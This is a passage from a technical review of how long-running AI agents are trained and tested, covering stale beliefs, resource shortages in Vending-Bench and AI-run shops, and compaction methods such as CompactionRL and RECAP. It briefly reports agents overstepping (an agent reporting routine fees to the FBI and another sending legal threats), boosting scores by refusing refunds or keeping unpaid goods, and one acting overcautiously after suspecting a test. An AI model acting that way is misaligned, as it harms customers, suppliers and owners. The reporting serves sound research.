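A change in the draw rate would have been hard to establish during the season. After 190 matches, the expected number of draws is about 48 at the historical rate and about 41 at the new one. Even if the rate had not changed, a shortfall that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. An agent that revised its beliefs after every unusual month would often be reacting to noise.

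Grady and colleagues report that runs in which the agent kept adapting lost 11.1 percent on average, compared with 49.6 percent for partly adaptive runs and 70.0 percent for those that never adapted. This difference may reflect which models tend to adapt rather than how much adapting helps. The fully adaptive runs they describe came from the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 7.9 and 11.2 percent on average across all their runs. It is also unclear how often agents failed to adapt. Grady and colleagues write that most runs never updated their statistical models, but their list of failures includes only seven runs that never retrained.

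Losing money doesn't prove that an agent failed to adapt. The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 percent, so someone with no special insight loses about 5 pence on average for each pound staked. The Premier League betting market is also very efficient, and its final odds can reflect injuries and team selections that the agents never see. Betting almost nothing may be the most sensible strategy. An agent that staked a penny per matchday would have beaten every model's average. In one run, GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after concluding that it had no advantage over the market.

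The results also come from a single season and five runs per model, partly because one run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. A human with two years' experience of building football models made 5.1 percent, but placed only 39 bets and had, by their own estimates, a 38 percent chance of a loss. Better evidence that the models could have done more comes from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 received the experts' checklist for a good betting strategy and lost an average of 0.7 percent over three runs. Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may need less help.

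### What a fixed sandbox can teach

Even in a sandbox that never changes by itself, an agent can learn to check some of its beliefs. For example, it may assume that only one file uses a function, then search the code and find three. Or it may move a file and later have to correct a script that still uses the old location. In both cases, checking improves the result within the episode, so training can reward it.

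A fixed sandbox gives the agent no reason to recheck facts about the outside world, because the staff list, the supplier's price and the provider's instructions are the same every time it looks. Rechecking them, like deleting leftover files from a disk that never fills, takes time and doesn't increase the agent's reward. Training therefore favours agents that rely on what they learned earlier, which is the wrong policy for the camera company.

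Many environments share this limitation. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) notes that ToolBench, WebShop and WorkArena, three common tests of agents, rely on fixed interfaces or self-hosted copies of websites, and leave out recovery from failures and any long-term record of users or tasks. Grady and colleagues suggest that agents may struggle because they train in static environments and then work in changing ones. The KellyBench results are consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require comparing agents trained in static environments with agents trained in changing ones.

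Such a comparison could be made in short episodes. The software behind Gaia2 lets developers schedule events and choose which ones trigger a notification. In a ten-minute episode, the agent could note a folder's location, a scheduled event could rename the folder without notifying the agent, and the agent could then receive a task that requires the folder.

If something changes in every training episode, the agent may learn to recheck everything. But if changes happened at a realistic rate, few ten-minute episodes would contain one unless the simulation moved the clock forward.

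### The cost of rechecking

An agent that routinely rechecked its assumptions would catch many stale ones, but this would be slow. If it had 300 facts in its notes and each took 20 seconds to check, checking them all would take 100 minutes before every task.

A better policy depends on how quickly a fact changes and how much harm an error would do. Suppose a fact changes at random at rate $\lambda$, the agent last confirmed it a time $t$ ago, and acting on an outdated version would cost $L$. If a check costs $c$ and always reveals the truth, it pays for itself when

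$$(1-e^{-\lambda t})L > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad t > -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1-\frac{c}{L}\right).$$

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and an error takes three hours to repair. If a price changes once every 30 days on average, the agent should recheck it after about 80 minutes. It can wait more than three days to recheck an address that changes once every five years. If an error about the price takes only five minutes to repair, the agent can rely on a price it checked two days ago.

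The agent needs at least rough estimates of $\lambda$ and $L$ to apply this rule. In a fixed sandbox, $\lambda$ is zero for every outside fact, so checking is never worthwhile. An agent might still know from its general training that prices change more often than addresses, but it would have no practice using that knowledge to decide when to check.

Some checks also take much longer than 20 seconds. Asking the purchasing manager to confirm an approval could take another two days, during which the price might change again. Even a quick check takes time, and GPT-5's results on Gaia2's tasks with deadlines show how much extra thinking can hurt performance. For important facts, it may take less time to arrange a notification or store an expiry date with the note than to keep rechecking.

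The agent also has to recognize which of its beliefs new information affects. If it learns that Dana has left, it should review the refund rule, any script that emails her and any account that only she can open. In STALE, even the best model was much worse at following such connections than at noticing that a new fact directly replaced an old one. Checking also helps only if the agent acts on the result. GLM-5 had already found the faulty draw rate three times but kept using it.

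## Running out of money, storage and other resources

An agent can run out of a resource even if it makes no mistakes and outside conditions stay the same. A vending machine empties because customers buy from it, and a disk fills because programs write to it. To avoid a shortage, the agent has to track how fast each resource is running down.

### How long a resource lasts

A resource is a stock with an outflow that uses it up and sometimes an inflow that replaces it. If the stock is $S$, the daily outflow is $o$ and the daily inflow is $i$, the time to exhaustion in days is

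$$T = \frac{S}{o-i}.$$

If the inflow is at least as large as the outflow, the stock never runs out.

Suppose the camera company's server has 120 gigabytes of free disk space. One agent writes 24 gigabytes of leftover files a day and never deletes them, while a nightly job removes 12. Free space shrinks by 12 gigabytes a day, so the disk is full after ten days. Another agent spends a tenth of its time deleting its leftover files, and its disk never fills. The table shows how many tasks each agent completes if a full disk stops all work.

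| Time | Agent that never cleans up | Agent that cleans up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 10 | 9 |
| 10 days | 600 | 540 |
| 14 days | 600 | 756 |

After four hours the first agent is ahead and has used about 3 percent of the free space. The second agent overtakes it only after 11 days, so any shorter episode would reward the first agent's policy more, even though that policy eventually fails.

The comparison also depends on how easily the agent can recover, because planning ahead matters most when a shortage does lasting damage. If the first agent could clear the disk in an hour once it filled up, and no backup failed in the meantime, it would do better than the tidy agent over two weeks as well.

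The formula assumes steady flows, which a business rarely has. A shop pays for its goods before it sells them, so it can make a profit on every item and still run out of cash.

### Six resources and how they fail

| Resource | What replaces it | What a shortage looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sales, or a top-up from the owner | Sudden: a payment fails |
| Inventory | Deliveries | Gradual: products sell out one by one |
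| Disk space | Deleting files | Sudden: a program can't save its work |
| Rate limits | Time | Sudden but temporary: a service refuses requests |
| Token budget | A new allowance | Sudden: the run ends |
| Human patience | Good results and fewer interruptions | Gradual: people stop reading and replying |

A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts in a given period. If the limit is 1,000 requests an hour and an agent sends 1,500 an hour, the service blocks it after 40 minutes and accepts its requests again 20 minutes later. The owner's patience can also run out, and it is harder to track because no command displays how much is left. An owner who gets 20 requests for approval a day may start approving them without reading them long before telling the agent to stop asking.

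Training systems usually meter tokens, steps and time, because these are what their limits restrict. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) goes further and tells the agent after each step how many tokens it has left and how many the last step used. Only the agent's own output counts against the budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), which covers agents in use rather than in training, also budgets tool calls:

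$$b_{t+1} = b_t - C(a_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the remaining budget and $C(a_t)$ is the cost of the latest action. Neither budget has an inflow, so the agent can economize but can't earn more.

Simulated businesses track money and inventory, and the agent controls the flow of both. Published training systems don't seem to score agents on disk space, rate limits or human patience, even though every sandbox has a disk that could in principle fill up.

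### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench, by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, was the first major test of whether an agent can keep a business supplied. The agent starts with \$500 and pays a \$2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders products by email, sets prices and instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a person at the vending machine, to restock the shelves and collect the cash. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies. Sales depend on price, product variety, weather and the day of the week. Each step is easy, but the agent must keep going for months of simulated time, up to day 222 in the longest run.

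By the formula, \$500 covers the fee for 250 days without any sales, so the fee alone could not bankrupt an agent within any of these runs. An agent could run out of cash only if it also spent money on products it then failed to sell.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured its final net worth, which includes unsold products at their wholesale price. The table shows five of the nine models and the one human player.

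| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day of last sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$2,218 | \$476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | \$907 | \$369 | 86 |
| Human | \$844 | \$844 | 67, when the session ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | \$594 | \$439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | \$373 | \$264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | \$335 | \$266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average but sold nothing in its worst run. Every model eventually stopped selling in at least some runs.

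The failures usually began with a delivery. A wholesaler confirmed an order by email and gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock them, but they often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported them missing. The agent only needed to wait for the delivery email, but many agents treated the report as a crisis.

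In its shortest run, Sonnet decided after about 18 days that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the \$2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. It still had \$476. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order arrived, then accused the supplier of fraud and sent increasingly extreme legal threats every day. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also misread a delivery, and later it began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them and did so for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

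Running out of money was therefore more often a result of these failures than their cause. Every model's worst run ended with a net worth of at least \$157, although some of that was in unsold goods. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

Tests with GPT-4o mini support this reading. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, sales didn't rise, and the agent often waited for the next day. But the agent sold much less when it started with \$100 instead of \$500, because it had less time to make a first purchase. With a \$5 fee, which alone would use up \$500 in 100 days, every run ended before day 100.

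### Newer models with the same starting money

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a full simulated year and makes the business harder to run. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end. The daily fees add up to \$730 over the year, so an agent that does nothing now runs out of money on day 250. The run ends once the agent has missed the fee for more than ten days in a row.

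The table combines scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) with two November scores from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet.

| Model | Average final balance (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | \$16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,500 |
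| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,200 |
| Grok 4.3 | \$35 |

An average can hide a run that collapsed, but the error margins on Andon Labs' leaderboard make this unlikely among the best models. If one of a model's five runs had ended at zero, the standard error would be at least a quarter of the average. In September, the margins for the top ten models were all less than a fifth of the average, so none of these models can have had a run that ended at zero, whether the margins are standard errors or standard deviations. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the 2025 models did less and less.

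Weaker models can still fail badly. Grok 4.3 lost 93 percent of its starting money on average, which is barely better than doing nothing. If balances can't be negative, even its best run must have ended with less than half of the original \$500.

An agent can finish with a high balance without running a business that could continue. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Less money goes out as a result, and the score doesn't account for any customers or suppliers the business would lose after the year ends.

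### Businesses with real customers

Agents have done worse with real businesses. Anthropic let a modified version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money over time, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell products, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the project, also ran vending machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent sold credits at its happy-hour discount, which brought in cash immediately but left it owing customers more in goods than they had paid.

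Help from staff makes such cases hard to interpret, because it gives the agent resources it didn't earn. Without that help, some of the machines might have failed sooner.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable account of the first two weeks. Early sales were strong, but whether the café can last also depends on its costs and how much of the budget remains. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a summary of a visit by the news site SFGate, describes another store as having no customers and losing money fast. It also mentions an earlier vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked its agent into giving away the entire inventory.

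In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses with no human help allowed. Each business had \$1,000, a bank account and a debit card (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. The last column of the table applies the formula to the average loss.

| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average loss in 77 hours | Time until \$1,000 is gone |
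|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | \$89 | 36 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | \$203 | 16 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | \$256 | 13 days |

These times are probably too short, since a new business spends heavily at the start and its advertising may bring in customers later. Over 77 hours, an advertisement that pays for itself in a month counts only as a loss. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least, although it sold nothing. A short test can therefore reward an agent for being too cautious with money, just as it rewarded carelessness with the disk.

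### Whether agents see a shortage coming

Some agents could plan ahead for a shortage even in 2025. In Sonnet's best vending run, the agent noted that it had 46 cans of Red Bull left and was selling six or seven a day, which gave it about a week's supply. Deliveries took a few days, so it ordered 60 more before it ran short. But in the same run it often checked only what was in the machine and ordered new products when it could have used those in storage.

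Showing an agent how much of a resource it has left can help. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave web-research agents a running count of their remaining tool calls. Without the count, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its budget on one direct search after another and failed to answer the question. With it, the agent chose its strategy based on how many calls remained.

Estimating how much more a task will need is harder. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget constraint, then replayed each run to the same model turn by turn. At every turn, they asked the model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. They tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software bugs and a simulated warehouse.

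In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

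The warehouse simulation covered 24 weeks in 12 turns, with limits on money, time and storage space. Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple projection. If a run of $T$ turns has cost $C_k$ after $k$ turns, the projected remaining cost is

$$\hat R = \frac{C_k}{k}\,T - C_k.$$

If spending continues at the same rate, an agent that has spent \$40,000 after four of the 12 turns will spend another \$80,000. The models usually predicted storage use more accurately than this kind of projection did, particularly early in the run, but for money the projection was often about as accurate. An agent that can run a program could do this calculation at every turn.

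*BAGEN* tests whether a model can estimate a cost when asked. The estimates had no effect on the runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would make an estimate unprompted or change its plans because of it. In KellyBench, agents could see their balance before every bet, yet six of the 25 runs lost everything.

Agents can also be too cautious. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was in a test, and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly, paying about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes the model's low score only partly to its reluctance to take risks.

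Training improves some of these skills more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzles. Learning from worked examples raised its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5 to about 90 percent. But even after further reinforcement learning, only 47 percent of the ranges it predicted for remaining token use contained the true value. Models trained to estimate token use on either the puzzles or the searches kept only 17 to 36 percent of their reward when switched to the other task.

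## Training with longer time limits and context compaction

Letting episodes run longer is the most direct way to train agents on obstacles that appear only in long runs. But longer episodes delay every model update and produce more text than fits in the context window. Developers have responded by raising time limits in stages and training agents to continue from summaries of their own history.

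### Splitting demonstrations that don't fit

*KLong* trains an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper, writes code for its experiments and runs them, which can take about 12 hours. The main test is PaperBench, in which a judge model grades the code for each of 20 papers against criteria written by that paper's authors.

Training begins with imitation. The developers collected thousands of runs by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and kept those with good scores. These runs were too long for the context window of the model in training, so the developers cut each one into overlapping pieces. They put the same beginning, $p$, in front of every piece. It contains the task instructions and the part of the run in which the agent reads the paper. Let $s_t$ be what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ what it does. If piece $i$ starts at step $t_i$ and has $L$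 steps, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \sum_{t=t_i}^{t_i+L-1} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid p, s_{t_i}, a_{t_i}, \ldots, s_t).$$

Suppose a run has 700 steps after the agent reads the paper, and is split into pieces of up to 200 steps, with neighbouring pieces sharing 50. The pieces start at steps 1, 151, 301, 451 and 601. The model trains on step 301 twice, once with the previous 150 steps in context and once with only the beginning of the run. In the last piece, the paper is still in context but what the agent decided at step 100 is not, so the model has to learn to work from the files and recent results.

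Training on the split runs raised the PaperBench score from 38.63 to 55.92. The average run grew from 114.9 turns to 732.7 and from 1.52 hours to 8.88. The ablation didn't include a model trained on only the first piece of each demonstration, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the later parts of long runs and how much from imitating a better agent.

### Raising the limit in stages

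The developers then used reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and six hours. At the limit, the system stops the agent, and a judge model grades the code written so far. The rollouts are also too long for the context window, so the system splits them the same way as the demonstrations.

| Training so far | Share of a 12-hour task | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | No reinforcement learning | 38.63 |
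| Split demonstrations | No reinforcement learning | 55.92 |
| Two-hour limit | 17% | 57.29 |
| Four-hour limit | 33% | 58.65 |
| Six-hour limit | 50% | 62.59 |

The three stages together added 6.67 points, less than half as much as the demonstrations. The last stage added the most, possibly because a short limit leaves out much of the experimental work. In one run the developers plotted, the number of turns rose quickly while the agent was reading and coding, then more slowly as it waited for experiments. A two-hour episode would contain little of that later phase.

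But *KLong* reports no run that used a six-hour limit from the start or kept the two-hour limit for the same amount of training. The gains could therefore come from the longer limits, from raising them gradually or from more training. Six hours is also shorter than the average run after imitation, so many episodes in the last stage probably ended before the agent would have stopped by itself. The limit may still be longer than Alibaba's episodes, many of which took at least four hours.

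A fixed time limit also makes most rollouts end at the same moment, so the judge receives all its work at once while the machines that generate rollouts sit idle. KLong's system uses this idle time to start rollouts for the next round and carries over any that are unfinished.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a limit on turns instead of hours. Their agent answers research questions by searching the web for text and images, within a context window of 128,000 tokens. The limit was 25 tool-use turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. The idea is that a weak agent wastes a large allowance by searching long after it has taken a wrong direction.

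The average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7, so even at the end the average run would have fitted within the first limit, and the higher limits mattered only for longer runs. Failed runs used more tool calls than successful ones at every step of training, which supports the concern about waste. Generating the rollouts for one training step took 14.8 minutes on average under the first limit and 25.3 minutes under the higher limits.

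For comparison, Tai and colleagues trained an agent with a limit of 75 turns from the start. It did about as well as the 25-turn agent at first, then got worse. They take this as a reason to raise the limit gradually, but the 75-turn run also appears to have learned from a stronger teacher model for longer than the main run, which did so for only five steps. A 25-turn run with ten steps of teaching also got worse, so the longer teaching alone could explain the decline.

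### Training an agent to write its own summaries

Compaction lets an agent work past the end of its context window, but everything it does afterwards depends on the summary. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of summary quality by changing only the model that wrote a coding agent's summaries. The agent solved 49.0 percent of software tasks with the worst summarizer and 55.5 percent with the best.

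CompactionRL makes the summaries part of training. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context window remain, the harness prompts the agent to summarize its work. The agent then continues with the system prompt, the summary and its two most recent turns. The agent can summarize up to three times in a rollout, so a model with an 80,000-token window can work through up to four windows.

Compaction divides the rollout into segments, each containing either work on the task or a summary. Every segment receives the same final reward, so the agent can learn to write good summaries without anyone specifying in advance what they should contain. Suppose an agent fixing the rounding bug at the camera company finds a second copy of the function in the refund code just before its context window fills up. If the summary mentions the second copy, the agent can fix it and pass the tests, and training makes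 such a summary more likely. Leaving it out causes the tests to fail, which makes that summary less likely.

The objective is the usual one for PPO, averaged over all $N$ tokens that the agent wrote in a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{i} \min\left(\hat A_{s,i}\,\rho_{s,i},\ \hat A_{s,i}\,\text{clip}(\rho_{s,i}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\right).$$

For token $i$ in segment $s$, $\rho_{s,i}$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its original probability, and $\hat A_{s,i}$ is its advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in a single update.

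Averaging over tokens matters because the number of segments varies between rollouts. A rollout with three compactions has four segments of work and three summaries. If each of these seven parts counted equally, the rollout would have seven times the weight of one that finished without compaction. When Li and colleagues dropped the averaging over tokens, the score on their software tasks fell from 66.4 to 60.0 percent, which is almost the same as the score before training.

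Credit also has to cross the cuts between segments. The system processes segments separately, and for each one it calculates a local advantage $A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ as if the final reward arrived at the end of that segment. This makes the reward look too close to early decisions. The correction is

$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i},$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in later segments, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is a second setting that controls how far credit travels back. If $\gamma\lambda = 0.9999$ and the agent writes another 20,000 tokens after a summary, the factor is about 0.14. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, chosen so that the system can process segments in parallel. Without it, the score was 63.0 percent.

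CompactionRL uses a value model, which can evaluate each segment from its own context. Group-relative training would give every segment of a rollout the same advantage, and it would have to wait longer for the slowest rollout when some rollouts need several compactions. A group-relative version scored 61.8 percent, 4.6 points lower than CompactionRL.

### How much trained compaction helps

Li and colleagues tested their agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The table shows the results for the model GLM-4.5-Air, with compaction on during all testing.

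| Reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries not trained | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL gained 6.6 and 4.9 points over the model that used compaction only at run time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no compaction in training, raised the scores by 2.7 and 2.3 points, so the remaining 3.9 and 2.6 points are a better measure of what training with compaction adds. The 3.9-point gain is about eight of the 200 software tasks.

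The evidence from the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash is stronger. With compaction on, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its software score from 50.5 to 48.2 percent, while CompactionRL raised it to 56.0 percent. Training an agent only with its full history in view can evidently make it worse at working from a summary.

Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. It scored 64.0 percent on the software tasks, less than the CompactionRL model scored with half the window. But when they gave the CompactionRL model the larger window and turned compaction off, its score dropped to 61.8 percent. Agents seem to do best when they handle history the same way they did in training, which supports Cursor's and Alibaba's choice of harness.

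Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2. It did so even though the model has a context window of a million tokens, five times as large as its predecessor's, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the model's release.

Cursor trains its coding agent with a similar method. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how the agent summarizes its own work during training, with the final reward applied to every token in the chain. They compared it with a baseline that used a carefully written summarization prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained agent's prompt was little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the baseline, and it lost half as much accuracy to compaction. In CompactionRL, by contrast, summaries grew longer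 during training. These results are compatible if Cursor's long prompt asked for unnecessary details and GLM's early summaries left out details the agent needed.

In one of Cursor's tests, the agent had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It worked for 170 turns and compressed more than 100,000 tokens of history into a summary of about 1,000. In the summary, the agent listed the files it had changed and the errors it had fixed, and noted that the program still stopped before drawing a picture. It also warned that one of its own changes might hide bugs. Such a warning could prevent the kind of drift that began with the camera company's note that a bug was "fixed".

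OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls the model the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In internal tests, it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. The announcement doesn't include the length of the training episodes, so these runs may have been far longer than any episode in training.

### Scoring a summary by what the agent does next

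The final reward is a noisy measure of a summary's quality. A good summary gets a low score if the agent makes an unrelated mistake an hour later, and a poor one gets a high score if the agent happens to rediscover what was missing. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal, based on the idea that after a good summary, the agent should act as it would have with the original history.

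Let $h$ be the original history, $\tilde h$ the shortened one, and $s_j$ the text that has followed the compaction before token $j$. The distortion caused by a summary $m$ is

$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s_j)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\right)\right],$$

where the sum covers the tokens the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the run. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.

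For example, suppose a single token decides whether the agent opens the refund code next. With the full history, the model opens it with probability 0.9. If a summary lowers this to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04. If the summary omits the bug and the probability falls to 0.3, the divergence is about 1.03, so the summary gets a much lower score.

The system trains the summary to reduce this distortion. It also trains the agent's later actions, by comparing the probability of each token with and without the full history. The model acts as its own teacher, and the method needs no extra rollouts. With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a 32,000-token window, the method scored 4.6 points higher on web research and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than training on the final reward alone. The web research test had 150 questions, so 4.6 points is about seven questions. The advantage was larger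 with a 16,000-token window, where the agent had to compact more often.

This objective measures whether a summary preserves the agent's behaviour, even when that behaviour is wrong. If the full history contains the false statement that the refund code is fixed, a summary that repeats it causes little distortion. Jiang and colleagues keep the final reward in the objective, but the reward can correct such an error only if the error affects the result before the episode ends.

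### Letting the agent choose when to reset

The agent can decide when to clear its history, instead of compacting at a fixed length. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORAL that gives the agent one tool to record its progress and verified facts, and another to delete everything else. After deleting, the agent continues with its instructions, the question and its notes. The sandbox and the task stay the same, so the episode continues in a new segment.

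CORAL also gives every segment the final reward of its rollout. It then compares all the segments from rollouts on the same question, which gives extra weight to rollouts with many resets. If one rollout succeeds in a single segment and another fails after three, the average reward across the four segments is 0.25, although half the rollouts succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that equal rewards give a failed detour as much credit as useful preparation. But they argue against giving earlier segments less credit, because the agent finds facts in them that later segments depend on. CompactionRL discounts earlier segments, and its ablation supports doing so for coding agents with a value model. Neither experiment settles what would work best for CORAL, which has no value model and divides its runs at points the agent chooses.

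CORAL's results provide little evidence about credit assignment across resets, because its agent rarely reset its history by the time reinforcement learning began. On GAIA, a test of research questions, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model reset its history 4.3 times per run and answered 20.4 percent of questions correctly. Training it to imitate runs by Claude Sonnet 4 raised its accuracy to 41.6 percent and cut resets to 0.21 per run. Reinforcement learning then added 1.2 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated tests, and left the number of resets unchanged. After training, the agent mostly took better notes and avoided filling its context.

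A small test by Zhu and colleagues shows the risk of a reset. They altered individual notes by hand during runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The agent often noticed the contradiction if the search results behind a fact were still in its history, but never if it had already cleared them. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact so that the agent can check it again.

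### From three handovers to hundreds

These methods give agents practice with long histories and with handing work over from one context window to the next. An agent can also encounter its own earlier mistakes, since a six-hour episode leaves time for faulty code to cause problems in a later experiment.

A three-week job would involve many more handovers. It lasts 504 hours, so an agent that fills its context window every two hours would need to compact its history about 250 times, whereas CompactionRL and RECAP allow at most three compactions per rollout. Suppose each summary keeps a particular fact with probability 0.99, and that a lost fact never returns. The chances that it survives three and 250 handovers are

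$$0.99^3 \approx 0.97 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{250} \approx 0.08.$$

An agent that loses 1 percent of its facts at each compaction would do well in training episodes with only three compactions, but would forget most of those facts in much longer runs after deployment. Saving important facts in a file that compaction doesn't change would avoid much of the loss, but the agent has little reason to learn this in such short episodes.

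The agent's environment also changes little during these episodes. The paper that KLong's agent reproduces stays the same for all six hours, as does the bug report in a software task, so a summary can keep a fact but drop its date and source without hurting the agent's performance. At the camera company, summaries could keep the rule "refunds over $300: ask Dana" through every handover, long after Dana had left. Better compaction would only make the outdated rule more likely to survive.

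Slow shortages also don't appear, since a disk that fills by 1 percent an hour is only 6 percent full after six hours. Each episode still contains a single task, so the reset removes the agent's scripts, notes and leftover files no matter how many context windows the agent used.

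## Training on chains of tasks without resets

A developer can give an agent practice dealing with what it left behind in earlier tasks by putting several tasks in one episode and resetting only after the last. Froger and colleagues at Meta measured how removing the resets between tasks affects agents, then trained a model in sessions without them.

### The same tasks in fresh and continuing sessions

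The team took tasks from two existing benchmarks and ran each one both in a fresh session and as part of a long sequence. The tasks and graders stayed the same, so any difference in success comes from the session.

The first group consists of 255 Gaia2 tasks on a simulated smartphone, in sequences of 4 to 20. The conversation, the agent's notes and files, and the contents of the phone's apps all carry over from one task to the next. An early task could make a later one impossible, for example by deleting a contact that the later one needs. Froger and colleagues chose an order in which this can't happen if the agent does every task as intended, and dropped 65 tasks that didn't fit, but they don't undo the effects of the agent's mistakes between tasks.

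The second group consists of 420 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Pro, which covers 11 software repositories. One session includes up to 40 of these tasks. Before each task, the system replaces the code with the version that the real developers started from. Only the conversation and the agent's home directory carry over between tasks, whereas in benchmarks such as SWE-Milestone, agents build on their own earlier code.

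The table shows average success in fresh sessions, followed by success in continuing sessions.

| Model | Phone: finding information | Phone: carrying out actions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% |

DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 and GPT-5.4 lost 0.3. DeepSeek's drop on the action tasks could be chance, but its drops on the other two groups are larger than their margins of error.

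The models were less consistent in continuing sessions, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5 percent of the coding tasks in all three attempts in fresh sessions but only 36.9 percent in continuing ones, although its average barely changed. It solved 60.2 percent at least once in both settings, so the share it solved only sometimes rose from 15.7 to 23.3 percent. The share of tasks solved in every attempt fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task group.

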